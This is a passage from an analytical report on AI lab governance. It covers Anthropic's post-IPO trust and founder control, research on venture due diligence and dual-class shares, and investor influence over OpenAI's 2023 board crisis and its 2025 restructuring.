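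The argument applies especially to partners such as Amazon and Google. A cloud company that resells Claude earns more when Anthropic releases models sooner, and Google also builds competing models. Class N shares give these companies part of the profits but no vote on who runs the lab.

The argument assumes that commercial pressure comes mainly from shareholders' votes, but much of it has other sources. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, revenue over a year would be about $67 billion. The listing raised enough cash to cover the gap for some time, but in the long run Anthropic has to keep increasing its sales regardless of who votes its shares.

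Google can also make part of its promised funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic postponed a major release, it could miss a target and lose funding when it needed it. The contract would therefore reward a faster release even if Google never asked for one. There is no evidence that Google has used these terms to influence a safety decision, and Anthropic has kept the targets confidential.

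Competition with other labs adds to the pressure. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and it will not slow frontier development alone. Even founders with complete control over shareholders would face both problems.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School raise a different objection, that people with the power to override investors can damage their own cause. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their main precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and accepted a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel.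 Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. He preferred Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. He expected trustees to push the company in their direction but to back down before they provoked investors into using that power. This is a safety argument for giving investors some power, since trustees who know the limits of their own power may last longer. But Fried made this argument in June, before Anthropic added the founders' share. If investors now need the founders' votes to end the trust, the trustees have more reason to worry about upsetting the founders.

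### Eleven people and seven board seats

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. At the listing, the trust had four members and one vacancy, so 11 people controlled the whole board, apart from a possible employee vote on one seat. Public shareholders cannot remove any of them.

The trustees choose their own successors and give the board's nominating committee advance notice. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. By design, they need not answer to investors. They don't answer to the public either, and nobody outside the company can vote out a trustee who neglects safety.

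Safety is not the trustees' obvious speciality either. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That may be too harsh, since trustees can appoint directors with the expertise they lack. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whose industry must test its products before selling them.

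The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it cannot stop a release itself. Its members could replace directors who permitted a reckless release, but they would first have to learn of the problem, and replacing directors takes time.

The founders are closer to the decisions, but if six of the seven were wrong about a risk, no shareholder could correct them. Founder control removes pressure from investors who want faster releases and from any who want slower ones, so its effect on safety depends heavily on the judgment of whoever holds it. The case for Anthropic's structure is stronger for someone who trusts these founders than for someone who expects control to pass to others.

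Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Shareholders who won every election could replace only about a third of the directors in a year. Many companies once used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all directors annually. Ordinary shareholders would therefore gain influence slowly after the founders' departure, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

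### What the listing added

Four days before the S-1 appeared, the Wall Street Journal criticised the trust for operating under undisclosed rules, in an article that Bilanz republished as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic then filed 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, its charter documents, an investors' rights agreement and its financing contracts with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Until then, most people outside the company could read only the charter.

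The contracts have large gaps because US rules let a company black out information that it treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic withheld chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's. Readers can therefore see that money depends on milestones, but not how hard those milestones are to meet.

Readers can, however, see rights that outsiders had not known in detail. For example, under a $42 billion commitment, Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Two agreements let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. Employees also lose their voting stock if they join a rival, so a researcher who leaves for another lab over a safety dispute loses that vote.

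The filing contains less information about safety practice. Lichtenberg quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, which encourages broad warnings that a model might cause great harm and discourages detailed admissions, such as how close a particular model came to failing a test.

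Audits have a similar limit. Auditors check whether a company has recorded its revenue and debts properly. Testing whether an AI model helps people build weapons is a job for specialists such as the evaluation group METR. The model venture contract makes an audit of the yearly accounts optional, while a listed company must publish audited accounts every year. Anthropic's filing also includes a letter from its former auditor and a note on the change of accountants.

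The law also gives directors and banks a reason to check the company's statements. Under the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in a listing can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration document, even if it did not mean to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable for damages, unless they investigated with reasonable care. By contrast, an investor in a sought-after private round may lose its place if it asks too many questions. Buyers in a listing could use this rule if Anthropic had misdescribed its safety tests in the filing and the error mattered to investors.

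Anthropic's listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue its directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders who think a public benefit corporation's directors have failed to balance profit and public purpose can sue only if they own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. At Anthropic's May valuation, 2% was worth about $19 billion, so very few investors could have met the test. At the listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares are enough. Courts usually defer to directors, so such a suit would be hard to win, but a small fund can now bring one, whether it worries about safety or thinks the board spends too much on safety.

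## What research on earlier startup booms shows

Comparing the AI labs described so far cannot show that competition weakens scrutiny, because the labs differ too much in age, country, founders and size. Economists have tested parts of that claim on thousands of ordinary startups.

### How long investors spend on a deal

In a survey of 885 venture capitalists in 2015 and 2016, respondents reported spending an average of 118 hours on due diligence for each investment, according to *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024). The average was 81 hours in California and 129 hours elsewhere in the US. The investors estimated their own hours and may have wanted to look thorough, so the true figures could be lower.

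One person would need about three working weeks to do 118 hours of checks, but a team of five could do them in two 12-hour days. The 48-hour deadline Anthropic reportedly set therefore does not by itself rule out a normal amount of work, though it leaves little time for outside specialists.

Instead of asking investors what they did, Fu and Taylor bought mobile phone location data and picked out phones that were regularly near a venture firm's office on working days. They then counted the hours these phones were near a startup's office in the 18 months before the firm invested, and did the same for startup employees' visits to investors. Their sample covers about 22,000 US deals from January 2018 to January 2023.

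Among deals at the same stage, in the same industry and in the same month, the eventual investor spent 13% fewer hours in meetings with a startup when twice as many rival investors met it each month. A 13% drop from the survey average of 118 hours would leave about 103. If the same relationship held for eight times as many rivals, the investor would spend about 78 hours, but that is a large extrapolation.

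Meetings also got shorter when the whole market was busy. They were especially short during the rapid dealmaking from spring 2021 to early 2022, and grew longer once the number of deals collapsed.

Fu and Taylor say that these results are not causal. Rivals may rush an investor, but a startup that attracts many investors may also need less checking because it has a famous team or unusually clear accounts. Investors with twice as many recent deals per employee also spent 22% fewer hours on each deal, which suggests that some of the drop in scrutiny during a boom comes from overwork rather than fear of losing a particular deal.

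The phone data also miss video calls, conversations with customers and time spent on accounts, and they show no meeting for 95% of the deals. The 13% figure comes only from the deals with a recorded meeting, at most about 1,100.

Less due diligence was associated with more extreme results in both directions, as one would expect if investors were guessing more, but not with clearly lower average returns. Using a simple model, Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours of due diligence would create value equal to 6% of the amount invested, or nearly 20% under other assumptions.

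The causal evidence on how due diligence affects startups is better. In *The broader role of venture capital due diligence*, Gonzalez-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues (2025) studied about 2,000 applicants to a UK seed fund that assigned reviewers at random. Among applicants that received no money, due diligence increased growth over two years but also made companies more likely to close. The founders seem to have learned from the process. A hurried round may therefore deprive a startup of useful criticism, although the experiment didn't test whether competition makes rounds hurried.

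Founders don't always avoid attentive investors either. In *How Does Active Involvement Benefit Investors?* (2025), Fu used the same kind of phone data and changes in how easy it was to travel between investors and companies. Investors who visited their companies more often because travel had become easier got better online reviews from founders and attracted more and better startups. This is causal evidence if easier travel affected the reviews only through the visits. But founders who welcome an investor's advice might still refuse to give that investor a veto.

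### When each investor relies on another

Fu and Taylor studied only lead investors, because the other investors in a round typically do little or no due diligence. Relying on the lead investor saves the others work, but it fails if the lead hasn't checked much. DeepSeek's founder was the largest investor in its first round.

In *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Professors Yifat Aran and Nizan Geslevich Packin describe how funds in a competitive market gain from speed and access, and each assumes that another has done the checks. The venture investor Bill Gurley calls this "proxy due diligence". As with demands for investor rights, a fund that did the checks alone would take the risk but share the benefit. Fund managers also face little legal risk, since their contracts with their own backers often make them liable only for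 gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Aran and Packin's main example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after raising money from well-known funds. They make a legal argument supported by examples and do not measure how often funds skip checks. FTX's founder had kept control of the company, so the case also does not show that investors would have caught the misconduct if they had controlled the board. Directors chosen by investors still depend heavily on what executives tell them, and they may be reluctant to look closely at a business whose value is rising.

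### Private money and founders' votes

When capital is plentiful, a demanding investor is easier to replace. *The Effect of Capital Market Characteristics on the Value of Start-Up Firms* formalizes this argument in a bargaining model.

A change in US law offers a partial test. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 exempted private companies from separate securities rules in each state where they found investors, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why firms stay private longer?* (2019). The Act also let investment funds grow, as NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* explains. Previously, a venture fund could have at most 100 investors without being regulated as a public investment company. The Act removed that limit for funds whose investors were all wealthy individuals or large institutions.

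In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020) argue that the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 increased the supply of capital to older startups, and that founders used their stronger bargaining position to keep their companies private longer. Of the startups that got their first financing in 1994, 26% later went public. Fewer startups go public now, and those that do are older.

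Because startups didn't choose the date of the Act, it provides better evidence than a simple trend. But it came into force nationwide just as the internet boom was beginning, so its effect is hard to isolate, and Ewens and Farre-Mensa call it only one of several causes. Staying private is also an indirect sign of founder control, since the founder of a private company may still answer to a board full of investors.

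Dhruv Aggarwal, Ofer Eldar, Yael Hochberg and Lubomir Litov studied shareholders' voting power. Their sample has 5,760 companies that listed in the US between 1994 and 2019, 614 of which had more than one class of shares, according to Freewritings (2021). They measured the gap between a controlling shareholder's share of the votes and economic stake. A founder with 60% of the votes and 15% of the shares by value, for instance, would have a gap of 45 percentage points.

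Founders had larger gaps between their voting power and their ownership stakes when private financing was easier to get, even within the same industry. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that plentiful financing did not predict dual-class structures in which someone other than the founder had control. If investors had simply become more relaxed about unequal votes, other controlling shareholders should have benefited too. The result therefore fits well with the explanation that easy financing strengthens founders' bargaining position, but it doesn't prove that financing caused the larger gaps. Investors tend to put more money into industries where founders are unusually promising, and such founders might get more votes in any market.

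In a later version of the paper, Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues attribute the growth of founder control to private capital and to technology that reduced companies' need for outside money. They also find that founders with more bargaining power were less likely to accept a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time or event. A reduced need for outside money can't explain founder control at AI labs, which need far more of it than earlier software companies did.

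Across all industries, 37 of the 90 companies that listed in the US in 2025 (41.1%) had more than one share class, according to Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*. Among technology companies, the proportion rose from 6.9% in 2000 to nearly half in 2025. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put the overall proportion for 2025 at about 35%, probably because they count companies with unequal votes, while Ritter counts any company with more than one class. Both series end before SpaceX's 2026 listing. Its shares give Elon Musk nearly 85% control, according to Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*.

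Ritter's figures also cast doubt on the idea that booms produce founder control. Investors poured money into internet startups in 1999 and 2000, yet only 40 of the 631 technology companies that listed then, about 6%, had more than one class of shares. The share was 46.3% in 2021, another boom year, and stayed at about 45% from 2022 to 2024, when few companies listed. Those later companies may have raised their private money on easy terms before the market turned, but the contrast with 1999 suggests that abundant capital alone is not enough. Investors also have to find founder control acceptable, and in an earlier abstract Aggarwal and colleagues pointed to venture capitalists' growing willingness to accommodate founders.

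### How more bidders can lead to worse decisions

Competition might do harm even if every investor has already studied the company. *Informational Black Holes in Financial Markets* (Axelson and Makarov, 2016) shows this with a mathematical model of an auction.

A founder without money has a project that is either good or bad. Each investor has some private information about it, which may be misleading. The investors bid for the right to fund the project, and only one can win. The winner sees the other bids and may still cancel.

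The highest bidder is the most optimistic, so an investor who wins learns that every rival thought less of the project. Investors have to consider this problem, known as the winner's curse, when they bid. A pessimistic investor knows it would cancel the project if it won, so the right to fund it is worth nothing and the investor bids zero.

A mildly doubtful investor and one who has found a fatal flaw both bid zero, so nobody can tell them apart and the information each holds is lost. Axelson and Makarov call this range of lost information a black hole. It grows with the number of bidders, because being the most optimistic of 50 investors is worse news about the startup than being the more optimistic of two. As more bidders compete, even investors with fairly good news start to stay out.

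This example uses the simplest kind of information in their paper, with invented sums of money. Half of all projects are good and gain $100 million, and the other half are bad and lose $100 million. An investor who studies a project always gets encouraging news if it is good, and gets encouraging news half the time if it is bad.

A lone investor funds every project that looks encouraging, which means all the good ones and half the bad ones. The average gain per project is $25 million.

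With two investors, each bids on only two-thirds of the projects that look encouraging. If only one bids, its own information makes the odds two to one that the project is good. But its rival stays out of one-third of good projects and two-thirds of bad ones, so the rival's absence brings the odds back to even, and the project is worth nothing on average. If both bid, competition between them removes the gain. An investor with encouraging information therefore expects no profit from bidding, which is why it is willing to stay out sometimes.

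| Number of investors | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Average gain per project | Average gain if investors pooled their information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |
| 2 | 89% | 56% | $16.7 million | $37.5 million |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | $13.1 million | $49.95 million |
| Very many | 75% | 50% | $12.5 million | $50 million |

Ten investors together have enough information to tell almost certainly whether the project is good, yet they make worse decisions than one investor alone. The table assumes that submitting a bid costs a little and that a sole bidder goes ahead when the project only breaks even. If bids are free, a better outcome is possible, in which the gain is largest with two investors and falls as more join.

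The result depends on what investors can learn. Extra bidders improve the funding decision if some investors can get news so good that it nearly proves a project sound. The number of investors who choose to enter also isn't the best number. In one of Axelson and Makarov's examples, where studying a project costs money, ten investors take part, although total gains would be highest with three and the founder would earn most with four.

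The most important assumption for AI rounds is that only one investor can win. If the number of winners grows in proportion to the number of bidders, the loss of information disappears in a large market, because a winner no longer has to be the most optimistic bidder. The published version, *Informational black holes in financial markets* (2023), lists joint bids and a prior commitment to ration allocations as remedies. An oversubscribed AI round that dozens of investors share seems closer to these remedies than to the single-winner case.

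The model's account of investors who walk away is the part that best applies to AI funding rounds. The investors in Thinking Machines' first round may have known that some funds had declined without knowing how serious those funds' doubts were. However, Axelson and Makarov did not test their theory on real funding rounds.

### Riskier companies and larger successes

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 US startups that first received early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27% had gone bankrupt. The researchers measured how hot the market was by counting the other startups that received their first funding in the same quarter.

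A startup funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile of market activity) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for one funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile). But among companies that went public, those funded in a fairly busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day of listing than those funded in a fairly quiet one. The successful companies from busy quarters also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

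Startups funded in booms failed more often, but the successes were larger, which suggests that investors were funding riskier companies. If investors had merely become careless, they would have funded worse companies, and even the survivors should have been disappointing. The arrival of inexperienced funds doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the same investors behaved differently in hot and cold markets. Only the experienced firms had notably larger successes in hot markets, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only those firms made money from the extra risk.

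To separate cause from correlation, they used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should not depend on how risky the next generation of startups will be. But pension funds and university endowments often set aside money for private investment as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds usually do too. The venture activity that results from this extra money is therefore a rough natural experiment. The effects were larger than in the simple comparison, which suggests that abundant money itself leads investors to take more risk. The method fails if something else, such as a change in investors' willingness to take risks, drove both buyout fundraising and the later choice of startups.

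This is the best causal evidence in the field that a boom changes what investors do, and not all of it counts against booms. In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf propose that extremely novel technologies may need hot markets to survive their early years, because investors otherwise fear that nobody will fund the next round. SSI, which spent two years on research without revenue, is the sort of company they describe.

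Careful selection also has limits in any market. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied the scores one venture firm gave startups it considered. The startups it funded did better than those it rejected, so the firm had some skill. But a startup's team score, which best predicted whether it would raise at least $1 million, did not predict larger financings or success. Scores for market and product predicted those outcomes better. Investors who backed Thinking Machines and SSI largely for their founders may therefore have relied on a weaker predictor of success. However, results from one venture firm may not apply to founders as well known as Murati and Sutskever.

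### Whether founder control costs investors money

Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one share class have beaten similar stocks comes from a comparison that also covers other industries. The table shows average three-year returns, measured from the first day's closing price, for companies that listed from 1980 to 2024.

| Companies | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar stocks |
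|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one share class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, more than one share class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one share class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Outside technology, extra share classes made almost no difference to returns, so they don't seem to raise returns in general. The technology comparison also mixes companies from different eras. Nearly half of the technology companies with more than one class listed in 2015 or later, compared with about 7% of those with a single class. Comparing each company with similar stocks adjusts for general market movements, but not for the differences between a software company of 2020 and one of 1985.

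Other research is also mixed. Lund (2025) cites evidence that investors in family firms with two share classes earn unusually high returns, but part of that return is compensation for extra risk. Adams and Ferreira conclude that economists still don't know whether having two share classes raises or lowers a company's value. They found no sign that chief executives of these companies stay in office longer. The companies' boards include more founders but otherwise differ little in makeup from those of other companies.

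According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), investors know the risks of founder control and tolerate them because they think the founder is often the best person to develop the company. If so, investors in a sought-after round accept weak rights partly because they have chosen to bet on the founder, and not only because competition forces them to.

### What does not carry over to AI labs

These researchers measured votes, bankruptcies, returns and hours spent in meetings, not safety practice. A fund could spend 118 hours on a lab's market, accounts and legal position without asking how it tests its models, and a fund that cut its checks by 13% might not have skipped any related to safety.

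The samples also leave out much of the money invested in AI. Fu and Taylor excluded investors that already held shares in the startup and companies that invest directly, which would presumably include Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet. Their data end in January 2023, before the rounds of 2024 to 2026. Most startups in these studies raised millions of dollars rather than billions, and none depended on an investor for scarce chips.

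The biggest difference is who bears the losses. Researchers studying dual-class shares have mostly asked whether the structure is good for investors, and Shill (2023) criticises this work for leaving out the costs to society. The favourable findings about hot markets leave out the same costs. A fund can come out ahead with more failures if its successes are larger, because it can lose no more than it invested. If it puts $50 million into each of 20 labs, it loses $50 million on a failed lab whether the lab ran out of cash or its model caused a disaster.

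## OpenAI: what investors without control could force

OpenAI raised billions of dollars from investors who could not vote for its directors. A nonprofit's board controlled the company and chose its own members, and OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But investors helped reverse the board's most important decision in November 2023, and later made OpenAI change its legal structure.

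Much of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission and also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The case produced sworn testimony and internal messages, which are more reliable than unnamed sources. But the witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, and several had money or a reputation at stake.

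### Microsoft's influence before the crisis

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three deals between 2019 and 2023. In return, it received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside the company. It could also take part in "major decisions" about how OpenAI commercialised its work, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

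Microsoft also used the size and timing of its payments to influence OpenAI. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that gives two examples. In 2019, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion, but the company invested only half of it, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Before the $10 billion deal of 2023, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the money, and OpenAI expanded its sales effort to reach that figure. Musk's lawyers chose these examples to help their case. If the examples are accurate, an investor with no vote was already steering the lab's work towards products.

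Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

The board announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also accused Altman of creating an environment unfit for developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported.

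In a deposition that Heath excerpts, former director Tasha McCauley confirmed six reasons for Altman's dismissal. Three concerned safety reviews. He had allegedly claimed approvals that changes to GPT-4 had not received, failed to disclose a test in India that went ahead without a review, and misreported legal advice about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. McCauley also cited his delays in adding an AI safety expert to the board, his failure to tell directors about ChatGPT before its release, and his false account of her views about a fellow director, Helen Toner.

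Several complaints concerned safety, but the charge was mostly that Altman misled the board. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired afterwards, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause. The two reasons are hard to separate completely, because directors can't judge whether a release is safe if the chief executive misinforms them about the tests.

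### The sequence of events

The order of events matters because the most important offer from an investor came before the staff's threat to resign.

| Date in November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Four directors, including Sutskever, vote to remove Altman |
| Friday 17 | The board announces the decision and makes Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom it has removed as chair, resigns |
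| Saturday 18 | Investors and executives press the board to bring Altman back |
| Sunday 19 | Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear in Murati's place. Late that night, Nadella announces that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft |
| Monday 20 | Employees publish a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signs it |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return under a mostly new board |

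More than 750 employees eventually signed, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. OpenAI had about 770.

### Which pressure changed the board's decision

Press reports described venture investors calling for Altman's return and considering a lawsuit. The investors' case was weak, since the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to its mission and OpenAI had told investors so in writing. Investors could more credibly threaten not to fund the company again. The board still appointed Shear on Sunday night, after a weekend of calls for Altman's return, which is fairly good evidence that investors' complaints alone were not enough to bring Altman back.

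Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had been preparing to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees who had expected cash had a financial reason to want him back. Thrive didn't need a vote, or even a conversation with the board, to have this effect. It is impossible to tell how many people signed the letter for that reason, because many were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little.

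Carrying out the threat of mass resignation would normally have destroyed the value of the staff's own shares, but Microsoft offered a way to avoid that loss. Heath describes messages in which OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. If current staff held all of the $25 billion, that was an average of about $32 million each. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion. The staff letter mentioned Microsoft's promise of jobs for everyone, but it isn't clear how much the signatories knew about the money.

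Toner, who voted for the dismissal, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission and made the staff's threat to leave much more credible, California Insider reported. Sutskever testified that he changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He testified that he worried about a mass exit and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft could have made the offer to protect itself and still have left the board with little choice.

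Microsoft therefore seems to have contributed a good deal to the reversal, and the venture funds much less. The staff's threat to leave was probably indispensable. It would have had some effect without Microsoft, because other companies were also eager to hire OpenAI's researchers, but few could have hired the whole workforce and supplied the computers it needed. Microsoft's licence also let it keep using OpenAI's existing models if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft had leverage as a potential employer and a cloud supplier, and an ordinary shareholder with the same economic stake would have had far less.

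### What Microsoft wanted afterwards

*The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Altman returned but faced an internal investigation, while Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat. The new board's first members were former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed.

During the crisis, Nadella called for governance changes, saying "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). At the trial he acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. His preferences had no legal force, but the board had reason to respect them because it was trying to keep its main supplier of money and computers. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board, Deannah Templeton, but gave up the position in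 July 2024 after antitrust regulators began examining it.

Before the dismissal, the old board had considered four AI safety researchers as directors: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally preferred candidates with startup experience. None of the four joined the new board. The published testimony contains no sign that Microsoft argued for or against a safety expert. Nadella asked for continuity and advance notice.

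### The limit on investors in rival labs

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the round was oversubscribed and OpenAI had asked investors not to fund five other companies: Anthropic, Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and the workplace software company Glean.

Altman had discussed something similar two years earlier. In an October 2022 exchange that Heath quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, and that only a few companies could ever do this. Brockman planned to offer one investor a place in a share sale on that condition.

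Musk and xAI asked a court to forbid the practice. The judge ordered Altman to answer under oath, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes his declaration, in which he denied telling any investor in the October round that it could take part only if it did not invest in competitors. He said OpenAI had instead told certain investors with continuing access to confidential information that they would lose this access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He called the restriction standard in the industry and necessary to prevent misuse.

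The court refused the injunction without deciding whose account was true. xAI relied mainly on news articles, which the judge treated as hearsay, and admitted that it could not produce a statement from any investor confirming its theory. Investors who wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI had little reason to provide one. xAI's finance chief said that one of OpenAI's investors had declined to fund xAI because of the restriction, but the judge gave this second-hand account little weight.

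Even as Altman describes it, the rule reduces scrutiny by the investors best placed to provide it. Suppose a fund receives confidential reports from two labs and learns that one spends ten weeks testing a major model while the other spends two. It would have to keep the first lab's figures confidential, but it could still ask the second why its tests were so short. An investor with access to only one lab has less idea of what is normal. Under the rule, a fund that takes an active role at a competitor loses access to OpenAI's confidential information just as it gains another lab's to compare it with.

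The restriction can reasonably be defended, partly on safety grounds. A fund with a director at a rival lab could pass on research secrets, deliberately or not, and help both labs move faster. As Altman describes it, the restriction doesn't obviously go much further than the competitor exclusion in the model venture contract, which also exempts passive stakes. But his declaration doesn't define "non-passive", and OpenAI has not published the clause.

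Despite the rule, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both OpenAI investors, were expected by February 2026 to join Anthropic's next round, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). They may have counted as passive investors in Anthropic, accepted less information from OpenAI or obtained an exception.

### How investors won a condition in an oversubscribed round

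According to press reports, the October 2024 investors could ask for their money back or renegotiate if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a further $40 billion in funding at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. SoftBank disclosed to its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of 2025.

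A company can have reason to accept such terms even when investors offer more money than it wants, because the size of those offers may depend on its promise to restructure. Suppose a lab wants $6 billion, and investors would offer $12 billion at its chosen price if it agreed to restructure but only $4 billion otherwise. The round would be oversubscribed two to one with the promise but $2 billion short without it. OpenAI later wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure. That is compatible with strong demand from the rest.

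Investors wanted the change because OpenAI's old structure capped their profits and gave the excess to the nonprofit. A $100 investment with a 90% chance of returning $50 and a 10% chance of returning $2,000 would return $245 on average. Capping the return at six times the investment would lower that average to $105. Microsoft's 2023 investment initially had a cap of that size, but the cap rose by 20% a year.

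OpenAI could replace a fund that alone requested safety reports, but it could not avoid the demand to remove the cap this way, because removal would benefit every new investor. Investors in the 2024 and 2025 rounds could also have made outside safety tests a condition, and OpenAI might have agreed, but no account of either round mentions such a demand.

### What the October 2025 restructuring changed

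OpenAI first proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) explains that they had authority because OpenAI was chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California, and their offices make sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes.

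The revised deal closed that October and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The stakes below are as of the restructuring.

| Holder | Stake | Main gains | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | About 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises more than tenfold over 15 years | Ordinary shares; keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors | Its claim to all profits above the investors' caps |
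| Microsoft | About 27%, worth $135 billion | Uncapped returns; rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing |
| Other investors and employees | About 47% | Uncapped returns on ordinary shares | No power to appoint the board |

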